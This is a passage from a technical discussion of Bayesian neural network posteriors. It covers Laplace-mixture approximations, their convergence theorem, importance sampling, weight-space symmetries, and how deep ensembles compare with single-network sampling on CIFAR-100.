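where $H_k$ is the Hessian there. This is the Laplace estimate of the probability mass around each minimum, the same quantity that MacKay used to compare models. A minimum counts for more if it is deep or wide. The weights can be very unequal, since a difference of 10 nats in loss between equally wide minima gives a ratio of 22,000 to 1. The mixture then behaves almost like a single Laplace approximation, and small errors in the Hessians could decide which minimum dominates.

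Egéa and colleagues prove that the distance between the mixture and the exact posterior falls as $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ grows as the noise variance shrinks. The theorem requires finitely many minima, with curvature that stays above a fixed limit when divided by $n$. A network with more weights than data points breaks this condition, because only the prior supplies curvature in the kernel, and that curvature divided by $n$ tends to zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the directions that produce most in-between uncertainty.

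They also use the mixture as a starting point for exact sampling. In importance sampling, each draw $\theta_s$ receives a weight proportional to $e^{-L(\theta_s)}/q(\theta_s)$, where $q$ is the density of the mixture. Draws that fit the data badly receive almost no weight, so the original network can make the predictions without underfitting. In the two-weight step-function classifier, this would nearly eliminate the reversed slopes that made up a quarter of the draws. In a large network, nearly every draw may fit badly, leaving too few useful samples, and Egéa and colleagues tested no neural network with more than seven weights.

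That network has two hidden tanh units, and its posterior has eight modes. This matches the number of ways to swap the units and flip their signs without changing the network's function. All eight Gaussians then make the same linearised predictions, so mixing them does not change the error bars. A network with 50 hidden tanh units has about $10^{79}$ such copies of every solution. Mixing can add in-between uncertainty only if it includes minima whose functions differ in the gap. The experiment did not test this because its inputs were evenly spaced.

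The usual way to find different functions is to train several networks. Bergamin and colleagues report that Eschenhagen and colleagues combined Laplace approximations from separately trained networks in 2021. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) suggests running an optimiser from several starting points, then adjusting the mixture weights of the resulting Gaussians to fit the posterior.

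Training several networks takes several times as much computation, but it can improve predictions considerably. In David's CIFAR-100 experiments, averaging five separately trained networks gave a negative log-likelihood of 0.805, compared with 0.951 for sampling around a single trained network. Part of that gain came from higher accuracy (77.9% versus 74.4%). The single-network method was slightly better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.013 versus 0.017.
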